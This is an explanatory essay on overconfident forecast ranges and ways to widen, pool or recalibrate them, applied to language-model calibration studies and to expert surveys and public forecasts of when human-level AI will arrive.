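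With hindsight the difference looks predictable, since solar panels are mass-produced and a fusion reactor is a one-off project. For 2030, the models that Meng and colleagues used gave lower costs than the experts did for more modular technologies (those built from many identical units) and higher costs for less modular ones. But modularity would have been a poor guide to offshore wind costs, which rose for more than a decade even though the turbines are fairly standard products, then fell faster than experts expected. Correcting offshore forecasts in 2014 to follow the recent trend would have moved them in the wrong direction.

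As with the forecasts of COVID-19 and Ebola, any fixed shift would have improved the forecasts for one technology and worsened them for the other, while wider ranges would have improved both. The case for widening ranges is therefore stronger, and it doesn't depend on knowing in advance which of the two a new technology will resemble.

Shifting a forecast makes more sense when similar forecasts have repeatedly erred in the same direction. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many forecasts for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic after years of similar errors, so anyone using them has good reason to lower the projected costs. Solar costs can be checked every year, but human-level AI has only one arrival date, so forecasters can't accumulate a record of repeated errors to correct for.

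## How can a range be widened or corrected?

Better questions improve forecasters' ranges but usually close only part of the gap between the stated probability and the hit rate. Most ranges therefore still need some widening, which anyone who uses them can do afterwards.

### Asking better questions

In the usual method, the expert gives a low value, a high value and a best guess for a range whose probability is fixed in advance, such as 80%. In the four-step method, she gives the lowest realistic value, the highest and a best guess, and then says how sure she is that her range contains the answer, so she doesn't have to work out what an 80% range looks like. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies in which health experts and ecologists predicted disease rates or numbers of marine invertebrates. The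 experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. Two of the studies suggest that the four-step method is moderately better than the usual one, but they had so few experts (24 and 34) that the true advantage could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

Analysts have to convert each expert's range to the same confidence level, and a common rule is to scale it proportionally. If an expert is 60% sure of her range and the analysts want an 80% range, they multiply the distance from her best guess to each end by 80/60, or 1.33. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, the correct factor is 1.52, so the rule leaves the range too narrow even when she has judged her own confidence perfectly.

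Asking for the ends of a range before the best guess seems to do little to reduce overprecision, although it is meant to stop the guess from acting as an anchor. In three online experiments with 550 people in total, ranges contained the true value about as often whether people gave their best guess first or last. Both groups were overprecise, with 80% ranges that contained the true value 62 to 67% of the time on average. Giving the ends first made the best guesses slightly more accurate.

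People can also avoid naming the ends of a range. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided all the possible answers into bins and asked people for the probability of each. They call the method SPIES, for subjective probability interval estimates. A computer builds a 90% range by starting with the most probable bin and adding neighboring ones until their total probability reaches 90%. The table compares the hit rates of these ranges with those of 90% ranges that people stated directly.

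| Question | Stated directly | Built from bins |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC, a month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

The two temperature experiments are weaker evidence than they look. In Pittsburgh, the actual temperatures were all between 67°F and 73°F, so the 103 participants were in effect forecasting a single outcome. The experiment about presidents is a better test because it had 334 participants and 16 different answers. Using bins doubled the average width of the ranges, from 18 years to 36, but the hit rate was still 13 percentage points below 90%.

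The choice of bins affects how wide a range people give. In the Washington experiment, people who had ten bins gave some probability to about four of them, and people who had twenty bins used about six. Equally wide ranges would have covered about eight of the twenty bins, so finer bins produced narrower ranges. People may also infer from the first and last bins what the researchers consider plausible. A survey about arrival dates could get different answers if its last bin is "after 2100" rather than "after 2050".

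Haran and colleagues also found that people who had used bins gave wider ranges afterwards, when they had to state the ends themselves. This suggests that bins change how people think. Hu and Simmons could not replicate the effect in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2023), the published version of the ten studies described earlier. They suspect that some people put a little probability in every bin because the form seems to require it, which would widen the range without making anyone less sure. Their studies avoided this problem by measuring everyone's confidence in the same way, and using bins usually raised confidence.

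This objection matters more to a psychologist than to someone who needs a forecast. If bins produce ranges with better hit rates, those ranges are more useful whatever the forecasters privately believe. But bins don't eliminate overconfidence. When Soll and colleagues had 594 people fill in bins for quantities such as incomes and home prices, confidence still exceeded accuracy by about ten percentage points. Telling some of them the true median reduced the gap from about eleven points to eight, because their answers became more accurate and their distributions stayed as wide as before. Giving forecasters relevant facts before they answer may therefore improve calibration as well as accuracy.

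### Calculating the widening factor

Suppose a group's 80% ranges contain the truth 50% of the time, and its errors follow a bell curve centered on zero. Half of a bell curve lies within 0.674 standard deviations of the center, so the ranges must extend 0.674 standard deviations to each side. To contain 80% of outcomes they would have to extend 1.28. The widening factor is the ratio of the two:

1.28 / 0.674 ≈ 1.9

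The same calculation works for any stated probability and hit rate. It gives a widening factor of 1.3 for the four-step method, which had a 68% hit rate, and about 1.4 for 90% ranges built from bins, which had a 77% hit rate.

Widening a range of dates by multiplying the distances from the median can move its start into the past. Suppose the earlier forecaster, whose 10th percentile was 2032, median 2040 and 90th percentile 2060, made her forecast in 2026. Multiplying the distances by 1.9 gives a range of 2025 to 2078, which starts before she made the forecast. Widening the range on a logarithmic scale of years from the forecast date avoids this problem. Her percentiles are 6, 14 and 34 years away, so the ends of her range are 0.43 and 2.43 times the median wait. Raising both ratios to the power of 1.9 gives 0.20 and 5.4, so the new range runs from about 3 to 76 years away, or from 2029 to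 2102.

Ratios also suit the errors people make in forecasting dates. An error of five years matters more for an event ten years away than for one fifty years away, and a problem that turns out to be twice as hard may take twice as long to solve. But in this example the early end of the range moves by only three years while the late end moves by 42, which is a large change to base on a factor from almanac questions. Ideally the factor would come from errors in past forecasts of dates, also measured as ratios. Forecasters should leave any probability of "never" out of the calculation and add it back at the end.

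The widened forecast can still guide a decision. The chances that the technology arrives by 2032 and that it arrives after 2060 have each risen from 10% to 25%. Someone who has to be ready for an early arrival now has a much stronger reason to prepare.

If the errors are biased, 1.9 is the wrong factor. Suppose technologies arrive one standard deviation later than forecast on average, and 80% ranges again have a hit rate of 50%. Moving the ranges later by that amount, which on a logarithmic scale means multiplying every wait by the same number, raises the hit rate to 71%. Widening them by a factor of only about 1.2 then brings it to 80%. Widening alone would take a factor of about 1.8 and make the ranges more than 40% wider than necessary.

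Fat tails instead make the factor larger. The table shows how much to widen a range with a 50% hit rate to reach a higher hit rate. The second row uses a moderately fat-tailed distribution (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom) and the third an extremely fat-tailed one (the Cauchy distribution).

| Errors | 80% | 90% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Moderately fat tails | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
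| Extremely fat tails | 3.1 | 6.3 | 32 |

The first two rows hardly differ for an 80% range, so misjudging the tails matters little unless they are extremely fat. The choice of distribution has a very large effect on a 98% range, and a few dozen past forecasts are too few to identify the right one. A widening factor is therefore a reasonable way to correct the 10th and 90th percentiles but an unreliable way to estimate the 1st and 99th.

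Analysts who have a record of past errors don't need to assume any particular distribution. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction to correct ranges from language models in *LLMs are Overconfident*, and the method works equally well for people. The analyst measures how far each past outcome fell outside its range, counting outcomes inside the range as negative distances, and sorts the distances from smallest to largest. For an 80% range and *n* past outcomes, she takes the distance at position 0.8 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, and extends both ends of every new range by that amount.

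Ruth, the invented forecaster from earlier, has ten outcomes, so the analyst rounds 8.8 up to nine. The ninth distance is four years, so her ranges widen from five years either side of her central estimate to nine. Eight years would have been enough to cover eight of the ten past dates, and the extra year allows for the small sample. On average, the new ranges will contain the answer at least 80% of the time if new questions resemble the old ones, which nobody can promise for technologies decades away.

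### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts with better ranges. Each expert states her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for test questions from her field, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. If an expert is calibrated, about 5% of the answers should fall below her 5th percentile, 45% between her 5th and 50th, 45% between her 50th and 95th, and 5% above her 95th.

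The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, stray at least this far from those proportions. If *N* is the number of questions, *s* the share of answers in each section and *p* the expected share, the analyst calculates:

2*N* × the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four sections

and looks up the result in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows three invented experts who each answered 20 questions.

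| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

The analyst weights each expert by multiplying the expert's calibration score by a measure of how concentrated their distributions are. Expert C's 90% ranges contain the true value 50% of the time, which is about normal for the professionals in the experiments described earlier. She would still have almost no influence, however narrow her ranges were, because concentration usually varies much less than calibration. Experts below a cutoff get no weight, and the combined forecast often depends on only a few people.

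*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the method beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 professional studies when tested on the same questions that set the weights. That test unfairly favors the method, because the weights are fitted to those answers. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, objected in 2008 that the advantage was much less clear when he left out one question at a time and predicted its answer with weights from the others. Cooke replied that this procedure is unfair to the method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight for that question.

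Colson and Cooke weighted experts by their performance on 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. The score multiplied calibration by informativeness, which measures how concentrated a distribution is. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies because their distributions were about twice as informative, even though equal weights were better calibrated. More informative forecasts are useful for many purposes, but this result is a weak reason to choose performance weights when the main worry is overprecision.

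The method also depends on test questions whose answers are known or soon will be. Good calibration on those questions is only weak evidence that an expert's long-range forecasts are well calibrated.

### Pooling several forecasts

Suppose one expert is certain that a technology will arrive between 2030 and 2040 and considers every year in that decade equally likely. Another is just as certain that it will arrive between 2050 and 2060. There are several ways to combine their forecasts.

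| Pooling rule | 80% range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Average the percentiles | 2041–2049 | 8 years |
| Average the probabilities | 2032–2058 | 26 years |
| Take the earliest start and the latest end | 2031–2059 | 28 years |

Suppose one expert is certain a technology will arrive in the 2030s, and another is certain it will arrive in the 2050s. Averaging percentiles takes the midpoint between their 10th percentiles (2031 and 2051) and does the same for every other percentile. The resulting range is as narrow as each expert's own and lies entirely in the 2040s, which both experts ruled out. Averaging probabilities puts half the probability on the 2030s and half on the 2050s. The variance of this combined forecast equals the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their central estimates, so disagreement widens the range.

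Park and Budescu applied four pooling rules, including versions of these three, to ranges from earlier experiments and showed that pooling can reduce overconfidence. The best rule depends on why the experts disagree. If they hold different theories and at most one is right, averaging the probabilities gives some weight to each theory's forecast. If they share a theory and differ only by small random errors, averaging the percentiles cancels some of those errors without widening the range to cover them. Experts on a distant technology usually have different theories, so averaging probabilities is the safer default.

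Pooling can't help when everyone makes the same mistake. If both experts had chosen 2030 to 2040, all three rules would return a range within that decade.

After averaging many people's probabilities for a yes-or-no event, organizers of forecasting tournaments often push the result toward 0 or 1, which looks like the opposite of widening a range. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why this can improve accuracy in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. First, each person has only part of the available evidence, and sensibly stays closer to 50% than someone who had all of it. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, find separate pieces of evidence, and both arrive at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying their odds to combine the evidence gives 49 to 9, or 84%, while the average is still 70%. Second, random errors near the ends of the scale pull the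 average toward the middle, because someone who should say 98% can err down to 80% but not up to 116%.

Widening and sharpening both aim at calibration. An individual forecaster's range usually needs widening because she is too confident in her own evidence. An average of many forecasters' probabilities may need sharpening because it draws on more evidence than any one of them had, so a group can be underconfident even if most of its members are overconfident.

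Widening a range conflicts with making pooled probabilities more extreme if someone applies both to the same distribution of dates. For example, squaring the odds of arrival by each year turns a 25% chance into 10% and a 75% chance into 90%. The dates that bounded the 50% range now bound the 80% range, so the forecast is narrower. This adjustment would make sense if similar pooled forecasts had proved too cautious in the past. It is hard to justify for experts who have read the same papers, because their evidence overlaps and they may all be wrong in the same way.

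### When widening does harm

Widening a range is a mistake if it was already wide enough. The table shows the average interval score (lower is better) for an 80% range that is 20 years wide, under two assumptions about how often such a range actually contains the arrival date, with bell-shaped errors.

| True hit rate | Left alone | Widened by 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 | 52 |
| 80% | 27 | 38 |

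Widening a range by a factor of 1.9 improves its score by 12 points if the range needed the correction and worsens it by 11 if it didn't. Widening by this much therefore improves the expected score only if the range is at least about as likely as not to need it. Based on the experiments, that is a fairly safe assumption for a range given in answer to a single direct question. A smaller factor is more sensible for a range obtained with a better method of questioning.

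Double correction is a danger because overprecision is now well known. A forecaster who has read about it may widen her range before publishing it, and a reader who knows the same research may widen it again. If each multiplies the width by 1.9, the final range is 3.6 times as wide as the original. The forecaster can't easily tell how much she has already allowed for overprecision, because her first guess and her attempt to be careful tend to merge. She can separate the two steps by first writing down low and high values that seem reasonable, without aiming for a particular hit rate, and then multiplying the width of that range by a factor estimated from people who answered in the same way. If she publishes both ranges, readers can see how much she has widened the first.

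If forecasters expect readers to widen their ranges, they may also narrow them to compensate. Agreeing on the method beforehand avoids this.

People stop using ranges that are very wide. Soll and colleagues give the example of being 90% confident that a journey will take between three hours and five days. Such a range may honestly reflect the forecaster's uncertainty, but a traveler would learn more from the chance of arriving in time for dinner. A government deciding whether to replace equipment by 2035 likewise needs the probability that the technology will arrive by then more than it needs the ends of a range. A wide distribution can still provide a definite figure for that probability. If the government would make the same decision at 10% and at 25%, there is little point in arguing about the widening factor.

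### Do language models escape the problem?

Language models gave ranges that were too narrow when Epstein and colleagues tested them on FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time, even though language models have read far more than any expert and have no reputation to protect. Asking for more certainty made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had hit rates of 63% for its 90% ranges, 59% for its 95% ranges and 64% for its 99% ranges. Alpert and Raiffa's students showed much the same pattern.

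Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it could access only part of its own probability distribution each time it answers. If that part varies at random, asking the same question many times and combining the answers should recover more of the distribution. They also calculated ranges directly from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to possible answers. These ranges had hit rates of 85%, 89% and 90% at the three confidence levels, so the model's probabilities reflected much more uncertainty than its stated ranges. Conformal prediction, with corrections calculated from 500 other questions, brought the hit rates of all the main models close to the stated levels.

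*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 larger and newer models on 1,000 forecasting questions, such as the size of the world's silver shortage in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 news articles published before the outcomes were known. Every model's 90% ranges contained the true value less than 90% of the time.

| Model | Hit rate of 90% ranges | Widening factor (bell curve) |
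|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 1.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 1.9 |

These hit rates are higher than the 40 to 60% typical of professionals, but the questions were different, and few of the professionals could search the news first. The models did worst on large quantities. Most had hit rates above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% when it was over 100,000. They gave wider ranges when their estimates were less accurate, but not wide enough.

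Like people, models do better when someone else sets the width of the range. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the age at death. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers checked these probabilities against official life tables. Models built for step-by-step reasoning were 54% confident on average and right 54% of the time, while ordinary chat models were 67% confident and right 53% of the time. However, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. For the 1-year width, average confidence across all the models was 34%, but the true probability was about 10%.

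Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had higher hit rates than their predecessors, so models released since may come closer to 90%. More reasoning also helped some models. The hit rate of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 rose from 65% at its lowest effort setting to 73% at its highest, though GPT-5.1 did best at the middle setting. But the outcomes in this test were known within about five months of the latest articles the models could search. A range for a technology's arrival decades from now has to allow for many more possible changes, and no test has yet shown that models widen their ranges enough to account for them.

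## How precise are the surveys of AI timelines?

Analysts cannot yet use hit rates to test whether researchers' ranges for human-level AI are wide enough. Instead, they have to compare people's answers to differently worded questions and see how much the answers change from year to year. The most detailed answers come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023; another wave followed in 2024. The 2023 wave is especially useful for judging precision because Tom Adamczewski has reanalyzed individual respondents' answers.

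### Three points from each person

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports surveys of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI venues. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

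Each respondent gave three points on a distribution. A random half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the "fixed-probabilities" wording). The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the "fixed-years" wording). Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The table shows when this average reached 50%.

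| Wave | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The fitted curves can misstate how sure a person is. Each curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve implied 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. These errors hardly change the average, but the raw answers are a better guide to each person's range.

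### What individuals said

The next table shows the 2023 answers, in years after the survey, from respondents given the fixed-probabilities wording. In each row, 15% of respondents answered at or below the early figure and 15% answered at or above the late figure.

| Milestone | Chance | Early answer | Median answer | Late answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| | 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 |
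| | 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| FAOL | 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| | 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| | 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 |

For HLMI, the median answers from people given the fixed-probabilities wording were a 50% chance within 20 years and an 80% range of 5 to 50 years, or about 2028 to 2073. A smooth curve through those answers would put the chance within 40 years at roughly 80%. People given the fixed-years wording thought HLMI was much less likely to come soon. Their median answers were a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

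Respondents' probabilities for fixed years also imply a wider range. The chance of HLMI reached 10% after 10 years and 50% after 40. If the wait grows by the same factor of four between 50% and 90%, the 80% range runs from 10 to 160 years. That upper end is an extrapolation, since nobody answered a question about HLMI more than 40 years ahead. But the wider range fits the earlier experiments, in which people were less overconfident when someone else chose the values and they only supplied the probabilities.

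The two groups were random halves of the same population, so their beliefs should have been about the same on average. But the fixed-years wording gave later dates in all three waves. Each person saw only one wording, so nobody gave contradictory answers. The range of 5 to 50 years contains both medians, so the difference doesn't prove that the range is too narrow. But if a change of wording can double the median wait, a respondent's range has to cover that instability as well as her uncertainty about the technology.

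### Every task, but not every job

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. But when respondents were asked about fixed years, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. In all three waves, the pooled medians were more than 60 years apart.

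When respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years, their median answers gave an 80% range of 5 to 50 years for HLMI and 40 to 100 years for FAOL. The HLMI range excludes the FAOL median of 70 years, and the FAOL range excludes the HLMI median of 20 years. These ranges are too narrow to cover the disagreement between the HLMI and FAOL answers, whereas the ranges for the two wordings of the HLMI question are wide enough to cover the disagreement between them.

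Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Before the FAOL question, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking of a difficult job may have pushed their dates later. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but worries about disruption seem unlikely to explain most of a 69-year gap.

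Some respondents may also have misread the question. The definition of FAOL explicitly excludes adoption, yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a specialist review of AI forecasts, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Researchers hurrying through a survey could make the same mistake.

Readers seldom see the inconsistency. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh also gave the FAOL date. Someone who has read that experts expect human-level AI by 2047 has probably not read that the forecast from a very similar question was 2116.

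The FAOL answers also show that the group was overprecise, because no date for FAOL would fall within more than about 70% of the respondents' 80% ranges. Here, each range runs from the respondent's 10% answer to her 90% answer. About 15% of the ranges end within 35 years of the survey, and another 15% don't begin for at least 100 years. If FAOL becomes feasible between 40 and 100 years after the survey, it will fall outside all of these ranges, or about 30% of the total. If it comes sooner, it will fall before the start of at least half the ranges, and if it comes later, it will fall after the end of at least half.

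Some respondents may have had different events in mind, but their ranges should also have allowed for the question being unclear. The same check on HLMI is inconclusive. If HLMI arrives between 20 and 50 years after the survey, the percentiles show only that at least 15% of ranges will miss, and calibrated forecasters would expect 20% to miss.

### Disagreement is not the same as uncertainty

A pooled forecast can be wide even when every expert is very sure. If a thousand experts each name a different year with complete certainty, averaging their probabilities gives a broad curve, but the same curve could also come from a thousand experts who all give that broad distribution themselves. The width of the average therefore doesn't show whether individual experts are overprecise.

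Taking the median probability instead of the mean removes much of the disagreement from the forecast. Suppose three experts give these chances that a technology will arrive:

| | By 2040 | By 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 100% |
| Second expert | 10% | 95% |
| Third expert | 5% | 20% |
| Mean | 35% | 72% |
| Median | 10% | 95% |

The mean puts 37% of the probability between 2040 and 2080, and the median puts 85% there. The median matches the second expert's forecast no matter how far away the other two are.

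In the survey data, this choice has a large effect. Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, treating them as two versions of one question, and took the median probability for each year. The table compares his result with the original method. (He gets 2110 for the FAOL median, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

| Question | Pooling | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
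|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 60% range, from the 20% year to the 80% year, is 79 years wide for HLMI and 792 for FAOL, but only 55 for the combined forecast. Combining two questions whose answers lie decades apart should widen the range, but the switch to the median narrows it by more. Adamczewski also used a different curve-fitting method, which had little effect.

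He has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one pools years or probabilities. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because a few people gave enormous numbers, which put the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI at about 457,000 years. Anyone who uses the median should also report how much the experts disagreed. For automation by 2048, the middle half of experts gave chances from 1% to 60%, and for 2103, from 25% to 100%. Many respondents were nearly certain that FAOL would be feasible by 2100, and many others were nearly certain it would not.

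The survey's published graphs show a third kind of width, a 95% confidence interval around the average curve. This interval measures how precisely the survey estimated the average opinion. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample was larger. Grace and colleagues point out that the forecasts had not converged. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

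### The 2026 expert panel

A smaller panel gives more recent forecasts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In April and May 2026, its organizers asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes. They defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

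- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100. If it did, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

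The year 2050 is easy to misread as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. Because the dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, a reader has to multiply their probabilities by 80%. The chances become 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The result is approximate, because the product of two median answers need not be any one expert's view.)

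This forecast is much less precise than the typical 2023 answer about HLMI. Its 60% range spans 61 years, from 2039 to 2100, while the median answers in 2023 gave an 80% range of 45 years. Asking first whether AGI would arrive at all may have reminded panelists to leave room for late dates.

The central date is surprisingly late, though. LEAP's milestone leaves out physical work, allows the machine to fall short on a tenth of the tasks, and lets it cost more than a person, so the milestone should arrive before HLMI. But the panel put it later than 2047, the date the larger survey had given for HLMI more than two years earlier. The panels contain different people, and waiting for most of the panel to agree could add some years. The institute also gives another definition in a footnote, under which a system must beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A forecaster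 who had that definition in mind would have reason to give a later date.

An earlier LEAP question caused a dispute about what its answers meant. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of that year, that each one best matched reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

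Critics objected that a share of votes is not the probability of an event. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 60% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another sees a 60% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses it, and a 40% chance that nobody does. Both expect an average share of 60%, but only the first expects a divided panel. If the second reports the most likely share instead of the average, she answers 100%.

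The institute reworded its report and announcement to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that reality most closely matches the rapid scenario. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that there was no "none of these" option. A member of the research team replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress than the slow scenario describes. That reading is reasonable, but it means a vote for "slow" could reflect very different expectations.

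The AGI question avoids the first problem because it asks for the probability of a definite outcome, a majority vote, but it still relies on the panel's future opinion to decide whether AGI exists.

### Do the forecasts move too much?

A coherent forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she knows that next year's evidence will persuade her to give an earlier date, she should give that date now. Large revisions should also be rare if her range is narrow, because her squared revisions should, on average, add up to the fall in her variance (Augenblick and Rabin's rule).

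Between 2022 and 2023, the survey's pooled HLMI median moved 13 years earlier, and 13 squared is 169. Whether that is a large revision depends on which range one compares it with:

| Range | Standard deviation (bell curve) | Variance | Share used by a 13-year move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled 60% range, 79 years wide | 47 years | About 2,200 | 8% |
| Typical individual's 80% range, 45 years wide | 18 years | About 310 | 55% |

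The pooled forecast is wide enough for a 13-year shift to be unremarkable. But an individual who moved that far in one year would have used more than half of the movement that should last her until HLMI arrives. (Both ranges are from 2023 and both are skewed, so the shares are rough.)

The revision is still only weak evidence that individuals are overprecise, because it compares the medians of mostly different people. The median had shifted by only one year in the previous six, so the average movement since 2016 was modest. ChatGPT also came out between the two waves, and a rational forecaster can occasionally make a large revision after unusual news. The addition of more conferences in 2023 doesn't explain the revision, because researchers from the new and old venues had similar opinions.

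More oddly, the forecasts for specific tasks barely moved. Respondents in both waves gave dates for 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and the medians moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. The expected waits for HLMI and FAOL, by contrast, each shrank by about a third. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about these distant milestones much more than about the steps toward them.

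The median forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) shifted even more, moving 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 and then 48 years earlier by 2023. But the pooled FAOL curve is very flat in the middle because opinion is so polarized. It takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50% and more than 700 to rise from 50% to 80%. A change of a few percentage points can therefore move the median by decades, so these shifts are weak evidence of how far individuals changed their minds.

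### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, avoids the problem of changing samples because the same few people revise their forecasts in public. Their *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027, which they chose because they thought it the single most likely year. Their medians were later because their distributions had a long tail of late dates.

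The table gives the median AGI dates of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two members of the AI Futures Project, from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
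| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row, by 29 years in total. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in sixteen. This suggests he responded too slowly to the evidence, though it is far from proof. Both men then moved their dates later during 2025, when progress seemed slower than in their scenario, and earlier again in 2026, when AI coding agents improved faster than they expected.

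News reports exaggerated how far Kokotajlo's forecast moved in 2025 by comparing his old most likely year, 2027, with his new median of around 2030. His median in April 2025 had already been 2028. The milestone he was forecasting also changed over the years, which may explain part of the apparent movement. Some of his early dates referred to human-level machine intelligence, one to a "point of no return" and another to the automation of nearly all remote jobs.

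By August 2026, the group's main forecast was for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these percentiles, assuming that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10th | 50th | 90th | Width of 80% range |
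|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 years |

The three work together and use the same model, but Lifland's range is about thirteen times as wide as Kokotajlo's. Almost all of the difference is at the late end. Kokotajlo's revision of a year and a half between January and April is nearly half the width of his own range but tiny compared with Lifland's.

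Less than three months later, the group made a much bigger change. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

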